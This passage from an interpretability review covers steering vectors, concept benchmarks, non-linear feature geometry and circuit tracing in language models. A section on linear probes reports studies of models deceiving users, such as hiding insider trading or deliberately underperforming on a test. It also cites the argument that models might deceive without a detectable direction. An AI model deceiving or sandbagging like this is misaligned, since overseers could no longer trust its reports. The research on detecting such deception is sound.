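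His experiment with different prompts shows that agreement between the individual differences is a limited predictor of how well a vector steers. For each behaviour, he built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Instructions and examples made the differences agree much more closely, and with some of these prompts, ten pairs produced nearly the same vector as the full set. But no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others.

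This is probably because an instruction makes every pair differ in the same way, which increases agreement between the differences whether or not the instruction has much to do with how the model chooses an answer. Agreement can therefore help us predict which of two datasets in the same format will be harder to steer, but rewriting the prompts to increase it won't necessarily make steering easier.

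Vectors computed for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. They mostly succeeded on the same datasets, but often on different questions, and for some kinds of prompt the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. This makes it hard to call any one of these vectors "the" direction for the behaviour.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

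Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but they don't resemble most uses of a chat model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on free text instead, using the Gemma 2 models with two billion and nine billion weights. Its 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the labels of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Each method that needed training data could use up to 144 examples per concept.

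The detection test asks whether a method can tell which texts contain the concept. Some of the texts are deliberately difficult, using a related word in another sense. In the steering test, the model follows ordinary instructions while a method pushes it to include the concept. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and the benchmark combines these scores by their harmonic mean:

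3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2 overall. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the instruction also scores zero.

The table shows averages over both models and two layers in each. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for each concept, both to detect the concept and to produce it. For detection, "prompting" means asking the judge model whether the concept is present.

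| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The difference in means detected concepts as well as any method but steered far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. A classifier that only counts words detected concepts nearly as well, so the detection score is less impressive than it looks. The linear probe matched the difference in means at detection and steered even worse, which fits the earlier finding that a classifier's weights partly cancel noise.

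The contrast sets may also have put the difference in means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini generated the examples that contain a concept and the Gemma model generated those that don't, so the difference in means includes differences between the two models' writing. The two groups could also differ in their mix of prose, code and mathematics. ReFT-r1 used the same examples, but it also trained its direction to make the model produce those containing the concept. It scored more than twice as high, so a single direction can do much better than the difference in means did.

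Later work has changed the ranking, particularly for sparse autoencoders. When Wu, Arora and colleagues chose the dictionary direction that best detected each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected directions by their effect on the model's output, and reported steering scores nearly three times those in the original benchmark. It also found that most dictionary directions either respond clearly to a concept in the input or affect the output, but few do both. That would explain why choosing directions by detection didn't improve steering.

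In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score, though below prompting's. They matched dictionary directions to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and used those tags as the concepts. Tags like "baseball" are simpler than many of the original labels, and prompting also scored higher with them, so the new sparse autoencoder score can't be compared directly with the original LoRA score. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept score of zero to some replies that matched the concept.

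*Steer Like the LLM* reports a method that beats prompting in both Gemma models at layer 20. The method trains an intervention to reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations. The gain came from replies that included the concept more reliably, but in the smaller model the replies also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that training settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In its tests on the smaller model, LoRA scored 0.914, compared with about 0.64 in the original benchmark, and a small trained add-on called a shift adapter scored 0.867. Raising the adapter's learning rate increased its steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 but lowered its detection AUC from 0.607 to 0.571, close to chance. The adapter is therefore good at steering and poor at detection, the opposite of the difference in means.

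All these rankings depend on one list of concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that concepts taken from sparse autoencoders are often very narrow, and that the benchmark samples its instructions without designing them to test particular concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues themselves say that the labels are often about single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. We therefore may not be able to infer much about steering honesty or refusal from a poor score for steering towards "Golden Gate Bridge".

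### Truth, negation and deception

Truth is a good test of generalisation because it should be the same property whatever a statement's subject or wording. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes that had seemed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Probes trained on plain statements often failed when the same kind of statement contained a "not". These probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in their training set.

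Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, offered an explanation that needs two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from an offset, they model the activation as

x = τ·g + τ·p·h

where g is a general truth direction and h is a direction whose meaning depends on negation. As an example, let g = (1, 0) and h = (0, 2). The difference in means for plain statements alone points along (1, 2), while for plain and negated statements together it points along (1, 0).

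| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The direction from plain statements gets every negated statement wrong because the product τ·p is positive whenever the statement would be true without the "not". In the example, h therefore tracks whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, much like the word association that Marks and Tegmark had tried to cancel by adding negations.

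Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional structure in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, and a classifier based on it distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy. This result is encouraging for directions, because one direction is enough to classify both affirmative and negated statements once the training set includes both. But researchers had to notice that negation mattered before they could correct for it. Other properties could be mixed with truth in the same way, and researchers will find them only if their test statements vary in those properties.

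Deception differs from falsehood, because a model can mislead with true statements or say something false by mistake. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive replies by Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. The probes' AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, a probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

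The probe transfers much better than the early results on negation would suggest. However, the 1% false-alarm rate comes from chats that have little to do with deception, and honest replies in suspicious circumstances might trigger the probe more often. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the performance promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

### What a conversation can change

Researchers usually compute directions from single prompts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked directions for properties such as factuality and ethics through longer conversations. Information that a model represented as factual at the start could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The change mostly affected information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of unrelated facts generally stayed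 the same.

The direction seems to keep separating two classes while the conversation changes which statements the model puts in each. If the whole direction had reversed, unrelated facts would have switched classes too. What we call "factual" may then be closer to "accepted in this conversation". For example, a model might come to represent "dragons exist" as factual during a fantasy game and still represent Paris as being in France.

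It also makes the problem hard to detect. Someone who uses general-knowledge questions to test a truth direction late in a conversation could find that it works well, even though it now gives the wrong answer on the topic under discussion.

The paper also reports that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so a steering strength chosen on opening prompts may be wrong twenty turns later. Tan and colleagues similarly found that adding only an instruction changed the effect of steering.

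### What further training can change

Further training changes a model's weights, so an old direction may no longer fit. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested this for the difference between questions that call for reasoning and those that call for recalling a fact. Earlier work had proposed a single direction for this distinction. A training method called DiRL computes such a direction once and keeps it fixed throughout reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers.

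Nabi used 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length to compare the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics. In the original model, the difference in means at the best layer told the two kinds of question apart with 99.75% accuracy. A linear probe had an AUC of 1.00 both before and after the training. But the average cosine between the two models' differences in means was only 0.453, and the average cosine between their probe directions was 0.445.

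The distinction thus remained easy to read even though its direction changed a good deal. The old direction may still have worked. With a cosine of 0.453, class averages that are 10 apart in the new model are about 4.5 apart along the old direction, which could be enough to separate the classes, depending on how much the activations scatter. The trait vectors from early pretraining still steered a finished chat model, and their cosine with the final ones was even lower, about 0.3.

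It's also doubtful how much we can learn about reasoning from the study. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.991, so the direction may largely separate the vocabulary of mathematics problems from that of trivia questions. Since Nabi didn't train the second model, reinforcement learning may not be the only difference between the two. In the last layer, the two models' activations for the same question had an average cosine similarity of 0.489, which suggests a very broad change. Even so, researchers should test a direction again after further training. A new probe's success doesn't guarantee that the old direction still works.

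### Letting the direction depend on the prompt

If one vector works on some prompts but not others, one remedy is to adjust the intervention to each prompt. The simplest way is to keep the same direction and vary the strength, as directional ablation does. The activation capping that Lu and colleagues used on the assistant axis also does this.

Abdullaev and colleagues vary the direction as well. If a₁, a₂, … are the averages of the negative clusters and b₁, b₂, … those of the positive ones, their cluster-matching method from earlier changes an activation x to

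x' = x + Σᵢ wᵢ(x) Σⱼ qᵢⱼ (bⱼ − aᵢ)

Here qᵢⱼ is the share of negative cluster i that the method matches to positive cluster j. The method chooses these shares mainly to keep the movement short. The weights wᵢ(x) add up to one and are larger for clusters closer to x.

Suppose that the negative clusters are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the positive ones are at (0, 2) and (6, 0), and all are equally large. The difference in means, (1, 1), would miss both positive clusters. Matching each negative cluster to the nearest positive one gives the shifts (0, 2) and (2, 0), which both arrive exactly. An activation at (1, 0), with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, gets a mixture of the two:

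0.9 × (0, 2) + 0.1 × (2, 0) = (0.2, 1.8)

Besides their results on refusal, Abdullaev and colleagues report that the method reduced toxic text more than earlier methods, without making the text less natural or harming performance on other tasks. A variant that keeps only the main differences between the cluster shifts worked as well or better with fewer directions. The shifts evidently have a lot in common, so a small subspace may be enough.

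Using clusters instead of a single direction makes the explanation less informative. With a single direction, one number measures how strongly an activation expresses the concept, and we can compare that number across prompts. With k clusters on each side, there are up to k² shifts, and someone has to choose the number of clusters, how quickly their influence fades with distance, and how strictly to match them. If every training prompt had its own cluster, the method would be a lookup table that could steer well on familiar prompts without explaining what they have in common.

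More clusters don't guarantee better generalisation. Because the weights always add up to one, a prompt unlike any in the training set still gets a full-sized shift, built from clusters that may be unrelated to the prompt.

An improvement over the difference in means also doesn't show that a concept needs several directions. On AxBench, ReFT-r1, with only one direction per concept, more than doubled the steering score of the difference in means. It is fairer to compare a set of cluster shifts with the best single direction that training can find, on prompts from outside the clusters. If the single direction does as well there, it is the better explanation because it is simpler.

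## What happens when a concept is not a straight line?

Adjusting a steering vector to each prompt can make up for a direction that fits badly, but some concepts don't fit a direction at all. The days of the week repeat, so no arrangement along a line can keep them in order and also put Sunday next to Monday. Researchers have found networks that use circles, spirals and other shapes to store such concepts. All of these shapes are counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, but some are a much bigger problem than others for explanations based on directions.

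### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for concepts that need more than one dimension. They first had to rule out pairs of unrelated concepts that happen to sit side by side. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either

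- statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or
- never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates aren't independent, however it is rotated. Knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one. Both coordinates are also active at most points. Real activations never fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each feature came to being reducible.

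The researchers searched with sparse autoencoders, which use only a few directions at a time and so tend to cover a circle with many similar directions, each active on one part of it. They grouped similar dictionary directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked for shapes. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for irreducibility, and all three formed circles in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method misses them.

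One test of whether models use the circles is to give them prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues then trained a probe to map activations to points on a circle, and used it to replace one day's point with another's. They set everything else in the activation to its average over all prompts, so that no other representation of the day could affect the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. In-between times also fell in sensible places. For example, "very early on Monday" was shifted towards Sunday.

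### Two days after Monday

Suppose Monday is at 0° on a circle of radius one, and each later day is another 360/7 = 51.4° round. Moving forward two days is a rotation through 102.9°, which turns a point (x, y) into

(−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y)

The table compares this rotation with a steering vector that adds the step from Monday to Wednesday, (−1.22, 0.97), to every day.

| Starting day | Position | After the rotation | After adding the fixed step |
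|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (−0.22, 0.97), Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97), Wednesday |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−0.22, −0.97), Saturday | (−2.12, 1.41), closest in angle to Thursday |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | (1, 0), Monday | (−1.45, 0), halfway between Thursday and Friday |

The rotation works for every day, but the fixed step works only for Monday. A difference in means does even worse. If one group of prompts contains each day once and the other contains each day moved forward by two, both groups contain the same seven days, so their averages are equal and the difference is zero.

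A single number could still store the day, for example with Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6. But two days after Saturday would then be 7, which isn't a day, so later layers would have to subtract 7 only in some cases. One coordinate of the circle isn't enough to determine the next day, because Tuesday and Sunday both have a horizontal coordinate of 0.62, but the days after them are at −0.22 and 1.

Yes-or-no questions are easier. A linear probe can detect Monday perfectly, because the projection onto (1, 0) is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day. Someone could train a good probe for each of the seven days this way and might never notice that the days lie on a circle.

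### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more elaborate shape in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as a fitted matrix times the list

(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry is a straight line. The others form circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit. The whole shape is called a helix because a line and a circle together make one.

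To test it, they took a prompt such as "a + b =", changed the first number, and patched in either the original activation or an approximation of it. The table shows how much each approximation raised the logit of the original answer in GPT-J, as a percentage of the increase from patching in the original activation. They measured each patch at the layer where it worked best.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
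|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix worked better than the principal components, and its circles did almost as well without the line. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. In the last three tasks, the helix did worse than the principal components, which suggests that the activations contain structure that the helix doesn't capture.

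Addition seems to rely mostly on the circles, but someone looking for a direction would have found what looks like a "size" direction. For numbers up to 99, the first principal component rises roughly in a straight line with the number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding angles, as on a clock. For the last digit of 27 + 35, the 7 is at 252° and the 5 at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the position of 2. Simply adding the two vectors would give a point at 216°, the position of 6, because the sum of two equally long vectors lies halfway between them. To add angles, a model has to multiply coordinates:

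cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

A steering vector can't do this because it adds the same amount whatever the other number is. In GPT-J, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 seem to do most of this computation, after attention heads have copied both helices to the last token.

### A curve that a linear probe can read

Text with a fixed line width is common in training data, so language models learn where to break lines. They see tokens instead of letters, so they have to work out how many characters the line already contains, how many still fit, and whether the next word is too long. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

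When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. A probe can read a position on such a curve if the curve also moves steadily in one direction, as a helix does, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a line.

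The curve lets attention heads detect when the count is close to the line width. An attention head compares a query with a key by their dot product. If the count lies on a line, then for any given line width the dot product can only rise or fall steadily as the count grows, so it can't peak where the two are close. On a circle, the dot product depends on the angle between the two points and is largest when they match. In Claude, some heads rotate the curve for the count against the curve for the line width, so that their dot product is large when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of how many characters remain.

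Removing the six-dimensional subspace at one early layer had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within that subspace with a different one changed where the model broke the line. A single direction can represent the final decision to break the line, even though it can't represent the count. The model stores the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a linear boundary separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't.

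Ten directions found by a close relative of a sparse autoencoder also describe the same curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Gurnee and colleagues consider the two descriptions equivalent, but note that the ten directions split one simple object into many pieces.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* trained a small transformer on a similar task. Early in training, removing the subspace for the count had no effect. The curve then appeared fairly suddenly, just as the model began to place line breaks accurately. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* looked for the curve in open models and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it breaks lines.

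### Storing a sequence by size

Circles and helices occupy subspaces of their own, but Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a representation that doesn't. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to memorise up to nine random tokens and repeat them. Small networks stored every token in the same space and marked each token's position by the magnitude of its vector.

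Decimal numbers work in the same way. The digits 2, 1 and 7 can share one number, 2 + 0.1 + 0.07 = 2.17. We can change the middle digit to 5 by adding 0.4. But no linear probe can detect whether the last digit is 7, because 2.17 and 2.27 both end in 7 and 2.18 lies between them. We have to peel off the larger digits first, layer by layer, so the researchers call this an onion representation.

They tried to change chosen tokens in the sequence, either by swapping a separate linear subspace for each position or by using the onion code. The table shows how often each method worked.

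| Length of the running vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear subspaces | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A third method, which gave each pair of neighbouring tokens its own subspace, worked 54% of the time in networks of length 128 and 97% of the time in networks of length 256. So only the two smallest networks needed the onion explanation.

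The onion code is the clearest refutation of the strong hypothesis, because no choice of subspaces separates the positions. It is also the least worrying for work on chat models, because it appeared in tiny networks of a different type, and the larger ones, which had more room, used linear subspaces instead. Nobody in this debate has shown an onion code in a large transformer, though the usual methods would probably miss one.

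### Who bit whom?

If an activation is just a sum of concept vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" should produce the same one:

dog + bites + man = man + bites + dog

Language models distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", so they must record which word plays which part. How they do this is called the binding problem. One solution is a separate direction for every combination of word and role, such as "dog as subject" and "dog as object". But that takes a very large number of directions, and nothing in the scheme indicates that both of these involve a dog.

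Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue for tensor products, an older idea from cognitive science. Each word (the filler) has one vector and each part in the sentence (the role) has another, and the model multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Let dog = (1, 0), man = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the sentences become

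dog bites man: [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

man bites dog: [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

Each column stands for a role. The first column holds the subject, which is (1, 0) for the first sentence and (0, 1) for the second. Reading a column is a linear operation, so a linear probe can still find the subject.

They fitted this scheme to sentences like "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. It explained over 60% of the variance in activations at the full stop in three language models, and over 90% in three models designed to produce sentence embeddings. They also used it to calculate how an activation should change when the subject changes. Patching with the calculated activations had almost exactly the same effects as patching with real ones.

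These sentences all have the same structure, and the researchers supplied the roles themselves, so we don't know how well the scheme works on ordinary text. Zhang and McCoy present it as an extension of the linear representation hypothesis, and a defender of the original hypothesis could accept it by treating "dog as subject" as the feature. But if the role vectors are perpendicular, the directions for "dog as subject" and "dog as object" are perpendicular too, so a "dog" direction computed from sentences with dogs as subjects would miss dogs that are objects.

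The onion code fits the same formula, with single numbers such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01 as the role vectors. Because these numbers lie on one line, a linear map can no longer separate the roles.

### Are these shapes still linear?

The usual reply is that a circular feature still fits a linear account, because the circle lies in a plane and activations can still be sums of contributions from many such planes. Engels and colleagues accept this and reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. On this view, researchers can keep most of their methods and replace the single direction with a small subspace. For example, they can remove a circle by removing its plane, just as they remove a direction with directional ablation.

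But the subspace alone explains less than a direction does. A larger projection onto a direction means more of the concept, while to interpret a plane we also have to know where the days are and that the angle matters. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* builds complex concepts from linear parts in another way, treating a concept such as "bird" as the region where several attributes, such as having feathers and laying eggs, all exceed a threshold. This works well for categories, but it doesn't explain how a model works out that two days after Saturday is Monday.

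A second reply is that some circles may be by-products of how networks store features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage. Each month was a separate yes-or-no feature, and nothing in the task required the months to be in order. The months still formed a circle, because "January" occurs near "February" and "December" more often than near "August", and a network short of space can use less of it by giving similar vectors to words that occur together. When the network had enough space, the months' vectors became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

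This account explains why GPT-2 has circles it can't calculate with, but it doesn't undermine the evidence from Mistral and Llama. In those models, correlations in text may have produced the circles, and the models may then have learned to use them.

Correlations also can't explain every circle. Prieto and colleagues trained another network on addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock, using data in which every pair of numbers occurred together equally often. The network still learned a circle, because the sine and cosine were useful for the task. Accuracy was 94% when they kept only the dimensions for the sine and cosine, and 3% when they removed only those dimensions. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish features that record whether something is present from features that record a value. Researchers can't tell which kind a model has from the shape alone, so they need to check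 the correlations in the data and intervene on the model.

### Why not allow any shape?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with letting a flexible network find whatever shape best fits a concept that may be curved. The paper studies methods for matching a network to an algorithm. These methods translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, swap the value of one variable, translate back, and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues used to find their illusory direction, uses linear translations.

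Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible translation is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input, and a flexible enough translation can look up the value that any variable should have for that input. The translation then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

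Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. They used non-linear translations to match language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time. During training, the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler, which suggests that its complexity is informative. But they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

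This gives researchers a good reason to prefer directions even if the strong hypothesis is false, since restricting the search to linear maps makes it harder to find structure that isn't there. Other restrictions are possible. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is non-linear, but its formula has only nine terms, and it failed when they shuffled the numbers. A curve specified in advance and tested this way seems no more suspicious than a direction, and probably less suspicious than a direction trained for its effect on the output.

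### Can a model know something without representing it?

In the essay that separated the strong and weak hypotheses, Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, also raised several objections to a more ambitious view. On that view, every feature is a direction, every direction has a meaning people can understand, and a long enough list of directions would completely describe the model.

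One difficulty is that the world doesn't come divided into simple concepts. It is unclear whether "dog" is one feature or a combination of breeds, and a larger dictionary of directions may just list more combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a model needs six directions, but a sparse autoencoder with enough capacity could learn nine, one for every coloured shape. Another difficulty is that some directions might be internal bookkeeping, like a loop counter in a computer program. Their meaning would depend on how the rest of the model uses them, so looking at the texts that activate them wouldn't help much.

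The deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can have knowledge without storing it in any one place. Suppose a chess program prefers one move because it searched many moves ahead and found better positions. Its choice appears somewhere inside it, but the reason for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as if it had the goal of reproducing but contains no representation of that goal. Smith infers that a model could pursue a goal or deceive people without having a direction for either, so searching for such directions can find bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

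One reader objected that we can't yet distinguish a model that doesn't use directions from one that uses directions people can't interpret. Smith replied that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the hypothesis would count against it, and gave the circles of days as an example. Another reader suggested that directions should appear wherever a model has to make a decision, because what matters then is the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. Smith called this an empirical question. The line-breaking results fit the suggestion well, since the count lies on a curve but the boundary for the final choice is straight.

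Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident, and that the field had largely moved away from the view he had argued against. He never disputed that many concepts have directions, and he cites the work on refusal as a good example.

### Which behaviours are affected?

These counterexamples apply least to behaviours that vary by degree, such as how sycophantic a reply is or how likely a model is to refuse a request. Such behaviours are not cyclical, and they often end in a choice between two options, where a direction is most plausible. They can still involve several dimensions, as the cones of refusal directions showed, but moving further into a cone increases refusal.

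Dates, counts and other ordered quantities are much harder to explain with linear directions. A linear probe may recover their values almost perfectly, as it did for the character count, even if its direction explains little about how the model compares or adds them. Researchers should therefore investigate further when a probe is highly accurate. They can plot the average activation for each value, then test whether a curve predicts the effects of an intervention better than a line.

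Relations are a less obvious problem, and possibly a more serious one for safety. "The assistant deceives the user" and "the user deceives the assistant" contain the same concepts in different roles. A deception direction might respond to both, or only to the version in its contrast set. Swapping the roles in the test prompts is an easy way to check.

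## What does circuit analysis reveal that a direction leaves out?

Even when a model represents a concept as a linear direction, that direction describes only one step in the model's computation. We can't tell from the direction alone which parts of a prompt raise the projection onto it, what intermediate steps the model computes, which later components respond, or whether the model could produce the same behaviour through a different computation.

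Suppose two models each have a direction for "I can't answer that". In model A, an unfamiliar name switches it on, while in model B it is on by default and a familiar topic switches it off. Circuit analysis can show this difference, but the direction alone does not.

| Question | Projection in model A | Projection in model B |
|---|---|---|
| About a famous person | 0 | 0 |
| About an unknown person | 1 | 1 |
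| About an obscure topic, with nobody named | 0 | 1 |

A contrast set of questions about famous and unknown people gives the same difference in means for both models, and steering can work equally well in both. The models differ only on questions that the contrast set leaves out. Circuit tracing suggests that at least one real chat model works like model B.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way to trace the computation behind one output on one prompt. They developed it mainly on a small 18-layer model and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has six steps:

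1. Train a more readable replacement for the model's MLPs. It consists of features, each of which reads one direction in the residual stream at one layer. When a feature is active, it contributes to the output of that layer's MLP and of all later ones. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises activity. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.
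2. Correct the replacement for the prompt under study. The researchers add error terms for whatever the features get wrong. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors between layers at the values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edges measure how much each node contributes to later ones.
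4. Prune the graph by removing nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
5. Read texts on which the remaining features are active, label the features, and group those that play similar roles.
6. Suppress or activate a group in the original model, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Fixing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes each edge the product of the first feature's activation and the weight connecting it to the second. The second feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" gets input from a Texas feature (activation 2, weight 0.6), a feature for capitals (activation 3, weight 0.5) and an error term of −0.2. Its total input is 1.2 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.5, of which the Texas feature contributes 1.2.

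In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from another prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Directions for Texas and California might have allowed the same swap, but circuit analysis also shows what activated the Texas features and what they combined with to promote "Austin".

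### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Asked for a rhyming couplet that starts "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues used the graph to trace the rhyme back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the line. The researchers had expected the model to pick a rhyme when it got to the end of the line.

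To test this, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, and suppressing them changed the wording to something that could lead to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. A boost to one token's score does not easily explain this, because the intervention came several words earlier and changed the words in between.

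A contrast set could probably have confirmed the plan, but someone would first have had to suspect that the model had a plan at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack features for some planned words.

### Refusing to answer by default

Haiku is also the model that resembles model B. Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. A group of "can't answer" features seem to be on by default, because they get input from features that are active in almost any chat. When the question was about Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated those suppressing features in the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently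 random sport.

Circuit analysis helps explain why models make things up. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named one that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Recognising the name seems to have been enough to weaken the model's default refusal, even though it didn't know the answer. A direction that separates known from unknown people wouldn't have revealed this, since Karpathy is on the "known" side.

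The account is incomplete. The interventions often had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Perhaps features for familiar names were still suppressing the refusal too strongly for the added signal to overcome. Something similar might explain why the vector for invented things didn't increase refusals in Gemma, but that study didn't trace a circuit.

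### From a harmful request to a refusal

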